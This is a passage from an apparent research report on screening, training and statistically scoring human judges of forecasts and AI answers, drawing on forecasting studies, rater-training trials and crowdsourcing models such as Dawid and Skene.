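| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 65% |
| Reasoning tests combined | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 53% |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 50% |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 | 50% |

The first row is the forecasting equivalent of a work sample, with about 21 questions in each half on average. The result is strong for so few questions, partly because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict. It also makes the work sample look somewhat better than it is, because both sets of questions came from the same period. Atanasov and Himmelstein found correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 between rankings from one season to the next. A good entry score goes out of date, so an organisation that relies on one for years is taking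 a risk.

#### Credentials and reputation

Every volunteer in the project had a university degree, so the figure for advanced degrees compares postgraduates with other graduates and doesn't show that education is irrelevant. In a later tournament, education correlated with accuracy at 0.13 among volunteers and 0.03 among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

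Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, as Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise it, gives some reason to be wary of choosing judges for their prominence. Experts whom governments, businesses and the media consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). Experts' ratings of how relevant their own expertise was were not significantly related to their calibration.

Burgman and colleagues tested reputation more directly. At six workshops, specialists introduced themselves briefly and then predicted how well they and everyone else would do on questions about the workshop's subject. People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), even where most participants were strangers. But none of the correlations between these ratings and accuracy was significant, and the researchers concluded that testing is the only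 way to identify the accurate experts.

The evidence against reputation is weaker than it sounds. Each group had 13 to 25 people and answered between five and ten questions. In a group of 20, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and hardly any predictor of judgment is that strong. Before discussion, the better-regarded experts were more accurate in four of the six workshops, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.39. The average across all six, weighted by size, was about 0.19, just short of significance. The true figure could be higher, because each group answered so few questions. Reputation may therefore predict accuracy about as well as a single reasoning test, but that is still far too weak to justify choosing one expert over another.

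*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, similarly found that participants' title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to their performance. However, people who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than those who hadn't.

#### Tests that take an hour

Reasoning tests predict accuracy better than credentials do, and several are free. Atanasov and Himmelstein combined a free test of numeracy with a free test of the ability to resist an obvious but wrong answer. Together, these predicted forecasters' accuracy just as well as a set of four tests that included two commercial ones. Questionnaires about personality and thinking style were much worse predictors. Forecasters who described themselves as conscientious were, if anything, slightly less accurate.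 Candidates for a paid job would also have a reason to answer such questionnaires in whatever way made them look good.

Tests closer to the work seem to predict better. In one small study that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, an 18-item test of whether a person's probabilities fit together logically correlated at 0.50 with accuracy, and a 9-item version at 0.39. Another test, which includes questions with no correct answer and checks whether candidates know to skip them, correlated at 0.46.

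Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute combined several such tasks with real forecasting questions. The abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that their one-hour test explains 75 percent of the variation in accuracy across a wide range of events. The top 20 percent of those tested forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters.

Explaining 75 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, well above the 0.74 obtained by predicting from forecasters' own accuracy on other questions. The 75 percent presumably refers to accuracy after a statistical correction for luck, or measured over many more questions. The test would miss some very good people, since a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an article about an earlier version in the newsletter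 Telling the Future, reports that the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40 percent of the variation and that the test was better at spotting the worst forecasters than the best. The test would therefore make a good first filter, followed by a longer work sample for those who pass.

### How AI developers screen judges

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known published example, OpenAI's selection of about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked AI answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI set soft cut-offs of 75 percent agreement with its researchers on both flagging and ranking, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

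The screening test checked whether candidates judged as OpenAI's researchers did, but it could not show whether the researchers were right. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test, to see whether people who had played no part in training the model would like its outputs. They agreed with one another about 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent in the screened group, so the comparison provides no evidence that screening made judges more consistent.

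Coyne (2026) finds that developers still select and check judges in very different ways. Their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the entry tests are, or whether developers still screen candidates for agreement with their own staff or have adopted a better criterion.

Under Coyne's distinction between judges' roles, testing whether candidates match the developer's answers makes sense only when they will apply the developer's own views. Judges of fact need relevant knowledge. Judges who stand in for the public need no special qualification, and an entry test could make the sample less representative by removing people with unusual views.

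### Does the skill carry over?

Irving and Askell thought developers could trust debate only if judging skill carries over between subjects. They accepted that knowledge often doesn't carry over but thought skill in evaluating arguments might.

Tetlock's experts made predictions both inside and outside their own specialities. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the correlation between the two was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. For short-term and long-term questions the figures were 0.53 and 0.44. So some of the skill does carry over, and the underlying relationship is probably stronger than these numbers suggest, because luck affects both scores. The usual correction is

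true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If both calibration scores had a reliability of 0.7, for example, the observed 0.39 would imply a true correlation of about 0.56.

Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee better judgment of work in that subject. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* asked researchers to forecast whether repeated experiments would confirm earlier findings. Their forecasts were less accurate for studies in their own area, with an average Brier score of 0.61 compared with 0.52 for other studies. That difference could be chance, but they were also more optimistic about their own area, where they put the probability of confirmation at 75 percent or higher in 63 percent of forecasts, compared with 51 percent elsewhere. Specialists who judge AI answers in their own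 field could also be too generous.

A method of choosing judges that works in one group may also fail in another. In Tetlock's 2005 study, experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") were better calibrated than those who relied on one big idea ("hedgehogs"), with a correlation of about 0.3. But the same trait had almost no relation to accuracy among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

All of this evidence comes from forecasting, whereas Irving and Askell's hope was about judging arguments. A developer could test that hope by having the same people judge debates in two subjects, such as medicine and law, and correlating their scores, but short tests would make transfer look weaker than it is. If candidates were as similar as those in the worked example, even perfect transfer would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.19 with 20 items per subject and about 0.55 with 100.

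## Training judges

Screening can only pick the best of the people who apply, so an organisation that can't find enough good judges has to train some. Even well-chosen judges need to learn the task. Most programmes mix written rules, examples, practice, feedback and discussion. Practice with feedback has the best record, while warning judges about common mistakes has often done little for their accuracy.

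### Written guidelines with examples

Guidelines define each possible verdict and settle cases that sensible people would disagree about. Suppose judges mark AI answers about medicines as safe or unsafe, and an answer is unsafe if following it could cause harm. Judges will disagree about an answer that gives the right adult dose but doesn't mention that children need less. The writer of the guidelines might decide that the omission counts only if the user mentioned a child. The guidelines should then show one answer that clearly breaks the rule, one that clearly doesn't and one that only just does, with the reasons for each verdict. After a trial run, the writer can revise any passages that judges still disagree about, as Wilde and colleagues did with their guidelines on news sources.

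*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of how medical schools and similar institutions prepare examiners to mark students' practical skills. In one study, 16 examiners remained unsure what standard to expect until they watched an example. Some then moved towards the official score and others dismissed it, particularly if they found the reasons for it unconvincing. Examiners who knew the score in advance paid less attention to the performance. Guidelines should therefore include the reasons for each official score, and trainers should hide that score until judges have given their own.

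### Frame-of-reference training

Frame-of-reference training shows judges whether they have understood the guidelines, which reading alone doesn't do. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 for managers who rate employees. The trainer explains what the judges will rate and describes what earns a high, middling or low score. The judges all rate the same sample and compare their ratings. The trainer then reveals a reference rating, usually one that experts have agreed on, and the group discusses the differences before trying another sample.

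For example, judges might score an AI summary of a court ruling from 1 to 5 for accuracy. The reference score is 2, because the summary names the wrong winner on one of the claims. A judge who gave it 4 because everything else was right learns that a mistake about the outcome outweighs several correct details.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis pooling the results of earlier studies, concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. It covered more than four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in the newer analysis and 0.83 in the older one, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means the average trained rater is more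 accurate than 69 percent of untrained raters. "Accurate" here generally means close to experts' ratings, so any mistakes the experts share count as correct answers.

Roch and colleagues found one of the largest gains in differential accuracy, which measures how well raters tell stronger from weaker performances on each quality they rate. This is encouraging for judges who compare AI answers, because their task is to put the answers in the right order, and a judge can do that even while marking every answer too harshly.

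Results with professional examiners are less impressive. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, ran a randomised trial with 171 doctors from 12 UK medical schools. In the 35-minute training, examiners scored videos of two students discussing asthma treatment with a patient, saw an expert panel's score and reasons after each, and then discussed the differences. They then scored two new videos, one of a good student and one of a student who, in the panel's view, narrowly failed. The control group scored these two videos before any training.

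Training had no significant effect on how close examiners came to the panel's scores or to one another's. But 37 percent of the trained examiners failed the weak student, compared with 21 percent of the untrained ones. Yeates and colleagues consider this a benefit because an examiner's verdict matters most in borderline cases. However, trained examiners also failed the good student more often (11 percent against 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance). Both groups gave between three and four correct fails for every wrong one, so the training may only have made examiners stricter. The panel's verdict is also debatable, because its members' scores for the weak student ranged from 10 to 21 out of 27.

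Trained examiners were slightly more confident that their scores would match those of other examiners, although their scores did not match any more closely. Such training could mislead an organisation that weights verdicts by confidence.

Thampy and colleagues also found mixed results. Some programmes improved accuracy or agreement, some had no effect and some made examiners stricter. Longer programmes were not consistently better. In a separate randomised trial with 47 surgeons, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar found that training had no significant effect on ratings of stitching and knot-tying. Experience may explain why these results differ from those of the meta-analyses. Students in a psychology experiment may never have rated anyone, whereas doctors already have their own idea of a competent performance, which a short training session may not change.

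Training may help weak judges most. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physiotherapists either to two 90-minute online training sessions or to studying the scoring guide on their own. The researchers measured accuracy as the agreement (kappa) between each person's scores and the correct ones.

| Group | Before | Just after | One month later |
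|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Low scorers, self-study | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| High scorers, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| High scorers, self-study | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Among the low scorers, more than half of the immediate gain also appeared in the self-study group. Some of that group's gain was probably due to regression to the mean, and some may have come from reading the guide, but it had almost vanished a month later.

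The trained group's lasting improvement looks better, but its members may have remembered the answers, because the final test reused three videos that everyone had already scored and the trained group had discussed two of them in class. Across all 36 people, the change in scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Agreement without accuracy

*Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested the components of frame-of-reference training separately. Teaching people the standards made them agree more but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group.

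This can happen because judges who adopt the same rule will agree whether or not the rule is right. Suppose five judges are each right on 75 percent of yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of the items. A trainer then teaches them a rule that gives the correct verdict on 80 percent of items. The rule might be to accept any answer that cites a respectable source, without checking what the source says. The judges follow the rule 95 percent of the time.

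| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 75% | 77% |
| Agreement between two judges | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 90% | 80% |

Each judge has improved slightly, but the panel has become much worse. Before the training, a majority usually outvoted any judge who made a mistake. Now the judges make the trainer's mistakes together, so a majority vote cannot correct them. These shared mistakes also increase agreement, so an organisation that measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the training had been very successful.

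Reference verdicts should come from a source more reliable than the trainer's opinion, such as a calculation, a court record or an experiment. If the only available source is an expert panel, the trainer should collect its members' verdicts before they confer and drop the items on which they seriously disagree.

Lessons about rating errors warn people against mistakes such as leniency, or letting one good quality influence their view of everything else. Such lessons have reduced the errors they target but had "virtually no effect on rating accuracy", according to *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, a US military research report. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that the lessons can even lower accuracy. A judge who has just heard a lecture on leniency may mark down good answers to avoid giving too many high scores.

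*Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) points out that differences between assessors can reflect legitimate differences of opinion rather than error. If a developer wants to know what judges value, training them towards a reference rating replaces their opinion with the trainer's.

### Practice with immediate feedback

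In the simplest form of practice, a judge gives a verdict and a confidence level, sees the correct answer with a short explanation, and moves on to the next item. McCusker and Hauenstein's *Rater training* supports this approach. According to its abstract, repeated practice improved accuracy in their experiment, and feedback increased the improvement.

Feedback also helped people recognise AI writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts and said which one an AI system had written. Those who learned the correct answer after each pair were right 65.1 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 62.4 to 67.8), compared with 55.4 percent (52.0 to 58.7) for those who received no feedback. Guessing would give 50 percent. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

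Several people in the group without feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they had a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. The researchers saw no such pattern in the group that received feedback. This is probably the best argument for feedback, because a person can apply a bad rule consistently for years, and practice alone may only strengthen the habit.

Recognising AI writing is a different skill from judging whether an AI answer is correct, and the 65.1 percent was measured while participants were still receiving feedback. Skill learned from feedback also may not transfer to other subjects. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research showing that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

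Practice items need to resemble the real work and must not contain accidental clues. If the wrong answers in a practice set are usually shorter, judges will learn from the feedback to prefer long answers. A trainer can check for such clues by testing whether a crude rule, such as "pick the longer answer", scores well on the set.

### Debiasing lessons

Debiasing lessons teach people to notice and resist common errors of reasoning. In experiments funded by IARPA, Morewedge and colleagues compared people who watched a 30-minute video with people who played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three biases, showed them acted out and suggested remedies, such as looking for evidence against one's first idea. The game put players in situations that provoked the same biases, then gave them feedback on how biased their choices had been, followed by more practice.

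The first experiment dealt with the belief that one is less biased than other people, explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances, and confirmation bias. The second dealt with anchoring (relying too much on the first figure one sees), social projection (assuming that others think as one does) and judging probability by resemblance to a typical case. In each experiment about 240 people completed the training, and about four fifths took a final test 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far bias scores fell from their starting level, in standard deviations.

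| Bias | Game, just after | Game, weeks later | Video, just after | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all three | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Second experiment, all three | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

These are large effects for an hour's training, and the game also reduced confirmation bias on types of problem it had not covered. But neither experiment had an untrained group, and everyone took three versions of the same tests, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with them. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other, although the game took twice as long.

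People who watched the video improved more at recognising examples of the biases than people who played the game. In the first experiment, the viewers' average score rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the players' rose from 36 to 59. Yet the game reduced bias in people's own answers more than the video did. A quiz on recognising biases is therefore a poor way to check whether training has worked.

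Less bias on these scales doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. Sellier et al. (2019) tested something closer to real decisions. They had business students play a game about confirmation bias either before or after an unannounced case in one of their courses, and those who played it first made better decisions on the case. The equivalent test for judges would measure their accuracy on debates or AI answers. Any improvement may not come from reduced bias, since the Good Judgment Project's training was meant to correct biases but mostly reduced noise.

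### Argument mapping

An argument map is a diagram of how reasons support or oppose a claim. The judge writes the claim at the top, puts the reasons beneath it, and joins reasons that only work together. The judge then puts each objection next to the point it applies to.

Suppose an AI system tells a tenant to stop paying rent and gives two reasons: the heating has been broken for a month, and the law lets tenants withhold rent if a landlord ignores a written request for repairs. A judge drawing an argument map would join these reasons and see that they don't yet support the advice, because nobody has mentioned the tenant sending a written request. That gap is easy to miss when the argument is a fluent paragraph.

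Argument mapping is less useful for catching false statements. If an argument relies on a legal rule that doesn't exist, the map looks the same as it would if the rule were real, so the judge still has to check. A tidy diagram could also make a bad argument look more respectable. Drawing a map takes several minutes, so mapping seems better suited to difficult items, or to a course that teaches judges to spot missing steps without drawing a map. A fair test would compare mapping with spending the same time rereading the argument or checking its facts.

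### Trials with journal reviewers

Scientific journals have tested training for peer reviewers, whose task resembles judging AI arguments because they look for faults in a long text by people who want to convince them. Schroter and colleagues published the best-known trial in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, reviewers who used a self-taught package identified more errors and recommended rejection more often, but the benefit did not last. Those who attended a workshop showed no significant improvement.

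*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled this trial with three other randomised trials, for a total of 616 reviewers, and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. The result is imprecise because the trials disagreed and the confidence interval was fairly wide. The analysis also combined the self-taught and workshop groups, which would hide a benefit limited to one of them. Report quality is only a rough guide to how many errors a reviewer catches.

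The meta-analysis's disappointing result may come partly from courses that were too short and too general, but not only from them, because it included a mentoring trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, also suspected that training had been too short and too general, and tested a more specific programme at the same journal. They randomly paired some of its new reviewers with experienced ones, who discussed the new reviewers' first three reviews with them.

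A more likely problem is that reviewers rarely find out which errors they missed. Workshops and senior colleagues cannot help with this if nobody knows what the errors are. An AI developer can do better by planting errors in otherwise sound answers and showing trainees afterwards where they were.

### A trial an organisation could run

An organisation that already has judges and gold questions can test its own training in about three months. It should begin by randomly assigning judges to the new training or to a control group. Before-and-after comparisons are less reliable because people also improve for other reasons. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course*, for instance, compared doctoral students' reviews before and after an 18-week course, but the students would have learned a good deal about research in that time anyway.

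The control group should spend the same paid time judging ordinary items without feedback. Otherwise, any advantage of the trained group could come from practice rather than the training. Controls can receive the training at the end, as they did in Yeates and colleagues' trial, which makes it easier to recruit participants.

Before writing the course, the organisation should set aside test items at random and keep them from the trainers. It should use different items for the immediate test and the retest, so that judges can't do well on the retest by remembering answers. People other than the trainers should establish the correct verdicts. The test should include both correct and incorrect AI answers, and the organisation should report judges' accuracy on each separately, because if judges reject more bad answers but also more good ones, the training may only have made them stricter.

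To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation of scores / difference to detect)²

In the candidate pool from the screening example, where half have a true accuracy of 75 percent and half 65 percent, scores on a 100-item test have a standard deviation of about 6.8 percentage points. Detecting a gain of three percentage points takes about 80 judges per group with that test and about 225 with a 20-item test. Morewedge and colleagues lost about a fifth of their trained participants before the final test, so an organisation that wants 80 per group at the retest would need to start with about 100.

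The retest matters because skills fade. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results on skills that people had learned and then not used. The loss was close to zero immediately after training but reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, and it was larger for mental tasks than for physical ones. Working judges use their skills, which should slow the decline, but without feedback they can drift back into old habits. A retest after eight to twelve weeks is late enough to catch at least the early losses.

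The organisation can then calculate

accuracy gained per hour = (trained group's accuracy − control group's accuracy) / hours of training

using the accuracy of each group at the retest. It should also record how long judges take per item, since a course that makes them slower adds to the cost of every later verdict, and whether their confidence has risen faster than their accuracy.

How long to train judges depends partly on how many items they will evaluate. Suppose a one-hour practice session raises accuracy by four percentage points and a six-hour course raises it by nine. The session gains more per hour (four points against 1.5), but the course gains five more points in total. Over 1,000 items, that means 50 more correct verdicts. At three minutes an item, the judge could instead have evaluated another 100 items in the extra five hours, so the choice is close. Over 10,000 items, the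 course produces 500 more correct verdicts for the same extra five hours and is probably worth the money if the gain lasts.

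## Scoring judges when no answers are known

Entry tests and training trials need items with known answers, and most items judges see at work don't have them. But organisations often send the same item to several judges. Two judges' rate of agreement only sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. With a third judge, an organisation can estimate how accurate each judge is, provided the judges make their mistakes independently.

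### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges mark the same AI answers as correct or incorrect. Half the answers are correct, and each judge is as good at recognising correct answers as incorrect ones. If judge 1 is right with probability p₁ and judge 2 with probability p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two people who guess will agree half the time, so it helps to rescale the agreement rate as m = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The equation then becomes

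m₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs have equations of the same kind. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1's accuracy:

(2p₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) bases its method for assessing online workers on this formula. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The rescaled rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For judge 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so p₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7.

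Two judges are not enough, because an agreement rate of 74 percent fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 1 and 0.74. Adding a third judge who guesses does not help, because m₁₃ and m₂₃ are then both zero and the formula no longer works. Bonald and Combes must also assume that the judges are better than chance on average, because reversing every verdict leaves agreement unchanged. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would therefore agree exactly as often as the three in the example.

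The estimates are rough when there are few items. With 100 items, the estimate for judge 1 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points if the same items had known answers. Matching that precision without known answers would take nearly 700 items. The estimates are also rougher when the other judges are less accurate. In Bonald and Combes's guarantee, the number of items needed for a given precision rises sixteenfold if the best judges available for comparison are right 65 percent of the time instead of 80 percent.

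*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) extends the three-judge method to give each judge a confidence interval. To assess one judge among more than three, the algorithm pairs up the others and applies the method to that judge with each pair. An earlier technique treated a group's majority verdict as the verdict of one "super-worker". That works only if everyone has judged every item, because otherwise the group's membership, and therefore its error rate, changes from item to item.

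### When judges share errors

Now suppose that judges 2 and 3 had the same trainer and picked up some of the same mistakes. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are both wrong on 15 percent of items instead of 6 percent, so they agree 80 percent of the time instead of 62 percent. Judge 1 agrees with each of them as often as before.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when judges 2 and 3 share errors |
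|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best judge now ranks last. Torrance (1994), a thesis on this family of statistical methods for medical tests, describes the same pattern. The methods underestimate the error rates of observers who depend on one another and overestimate those of independent observers in the same group. The danger is greatest when a disease is rare and false alarms are frequent, which is common in screening. An AI developer that asks judges to look for rare harmful answers may face a similar problem.

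With only three judges, the organisation would have no warning of shared errors, because three accuracies can explain three agreement rates whether or not the judges are independent. A fourth judge makes a check possible. Suppose judge 4 is right 75 percent of the time, makes independent mistakes, and therefore agrees with judges 1, 2 and 3 on 70, 65 and 60 percent of items. Comparing judge 1 with judges 2 and 4 gives judge 1 an accuracy of 90 percent, as does comparing judge 1 with judges 3 and 4, but comparing judge 1 with judges 2 and 3 gives 75 percent. The mismatch shows that some pair shares errors, but the same figures would arise if that pair were judges 1 and 4 instead of judges 2 and 3, and a fifth judge could show which pair it is.

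Software may not make this check. For each judge, Bonald and Combes's algorithm uses the two other judges whose verdicts correlate most strongly with each other. This gives the most precise estimate if all the judges are independent, but in this example it would compare judge 1 with judges 2 and 3, which is the worst possible choice.

Collusion is easier to detect in larger groups. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) considers a "cartel" of advisers who try to push the group towards a false answer. When all the judges err independently, one number per judge is enough to explain every pair's tendency to agree. A cartel adds a second pattern of agreement that an analyst can look for. The paper also shows that its method of combining verdicts, unlike a majority vote, withstands a small enough cartel.

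Judges who have never met can still make the same errors, because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose three judges are each right 95 percent of the time on the easy half of the items and 55 percent on the hard half, or 75 percent overall. Any two of them agree on 90.5 percent of the easy items and 50.5 percent of the hard ones, an average of 70.5 percent. From that average, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 82 percent for each judge, instead of the true 75 percent. Sorting items by difficulty and analysing the groups separately would reduce the error, if the organisation can tell which items are difficult.

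Adding judges does not help if nearly all of them make the same mistake. If everyone picks the longer of two answers, each judge will appear perfectly accurate. The method measures how closely each judge follows whatever makes the verdicts agree, and only outside evidence can show whether that is the truth. An organisation that relies mainly on agreement would therefore still benefit from a modest set of gold questions.

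### The Dawid and Skene model

The three-judge formula assumes that the two answers are equally common. Parisi and colleagues drop this assumption. They use covariances instead of agreement rates and estimate balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on items where the true answer is yes and on items where it is no. Their method ranks the judges correctly, but its accuracy estimates are wrong unless the analyst corrects for how common each answer is. For example, if 10 percent of AI answers are harmful, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.9 will appear to have a balanced accuracy of 0.74 without the correction.

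Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already proposed a more general solution. Their example was a patient's medical record, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows which of them is right. Their model allows any number of possible verdicts and gives each judge a separate rate for every kind of mistake. These rates form a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true answer and a column for each verdict. Here are the matrices of three judges who look for harmful answers, reduced to one column per true answer, since the remaining verdicts are all "safe":

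| Judge | Says "harmful" when the answer is harmful | Says "harmful" when the answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 5% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between two judges who make different kinds of errors. Judge A catches most harmful answers but also flags many safe ones, while Judge B misses more harmful answers but seldom flags safe ones.

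It would be easy to work out the likely truth about each item if these rates were known, or to work out the rates if the truth were known. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority verdict on each item, and calculates the judges' error rates from it. It then alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, it uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each possible true answer is. Suppose 20 percent of answers are harmful, and on one item judges A and C say "harmful" while judge B says "safe". The relative weights are

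harmful: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.050

safe: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.068

The probability that the item is harmful is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.068), or about 42 percent. The algorithm now rates "safe" as more likely, although two of the three judges said "harmful", because those two often raise false alarms.

In the maximisation step, the algorithm uses these probabilities to recalculate each judge's error rates. The item counts as 0.42 of a harmful answer and 0.58 of a safe one, so judge A's verdict adds 0.42 to A's correct alarms and 0.58 to A's false alarms. The algorithm also updates the overall share of harmful answers. It then repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

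Each round makes the judges' actual verdicts at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can still settle on a poor solution. It stops when small changes no longer bring improvement, even if a very different solution would be better. Parisi and colleagues warn that a majority vote can be a bad starting point, for example if most judges are weak. They recommend first estimating each judge's accuracy from the covariances and giving better judges more weight in the initial guess, which worked better than starting from the majority vote in their experiments.

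Even with a good start, the algorithm still relies on judges erring independently once the true answer is fixed, so a shared misconception or a set of hard items misleads it much as it misleads the three-judge formula. More detailed matrices also need more data. With five possible verdicts, an organisation must estimate 20 separate rates for each judge, and it may have seen only a handful of that judge's verdicts on the rarest kind of item.

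### A trial on preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid and Skene model to human preferences between AI answers. They object that developers often treat a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-nothing vote. In their version, a judge can prefer either answer or call a tie, so each confusion matrix has three rows and three columns. A judge's reliability score is their chance of giving the right verdict, averaged over the three possible true verdicts. Someone choosing at random would score 0.33.

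One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 judges. Their reliability scores averaged 0.65, and most fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A few judges scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labelled very few items, so it would be unfair to dismiss them for their scores. The other dataset, part of HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons, but its publishers did not release the judges' identities. Huang and colleagues therefore treated all labels in the same position in the data as the work of one judge. The six scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but they do not describe any individual if different people supplied the labels in the same position.

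The model classed many more pairs as ties than simple vote counting did, 29 percent rather than 12 on MultiPref and 32 percent rather than 12 on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties and trained AI systems on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those on which reliable judges agreed. They then measured how often each system's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on a benchmark of difficult requests. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a common method, the win rate rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. When they kept the extra weight but replaced the Dawid and Skene estimates with ordinary vote counting, the win rate was only 42.5 percent. For a Qwen model trained with the same method, however, the win rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

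The new method did better in most of the other comparisons, so it seems useful for training. The experiment does not show that the reliability scores are accurate, because there were no known answers to check them against. Dropping doubtful pairs might help even if the scores were poor measures of individual judges' reliability. Filtering out the pairs that judges were least confident about raised the Llama win rate to 45.2 percent, a gain about half as large as the full method's. The model also assumes that every comparison has a true preference, so a judge with unusual but consistent tastes would get a low score.

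### Similarity to other judges

An organisation may not need a statistical model to find its better judges. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues simply calculated how often each person agreed with everyone else. If the others are right more often than not, a more accurate judge will agree with them more. For yes-or-no items with independent errors,

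difference in agreement = difference in accuracy × (2 × average accuracy of the others − 1)

If the other judges are right 75 percent of the time, a judge who is 80 percent accurate will agree with them on 65 percent of items, and a judge who is 70 percent accurate will agree with them on 60 percent. A ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a five-point gap in agreement. If the others are right only 60 percent of the time, the gap in agreement shrinks to two points, which is hard to detect without many items. If the others are usually wrong, the more accurate judge will agree with them less often than the less accurate one.

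Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four sets of decisions whose correct answers were known. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking people by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

| Task | People | Items | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
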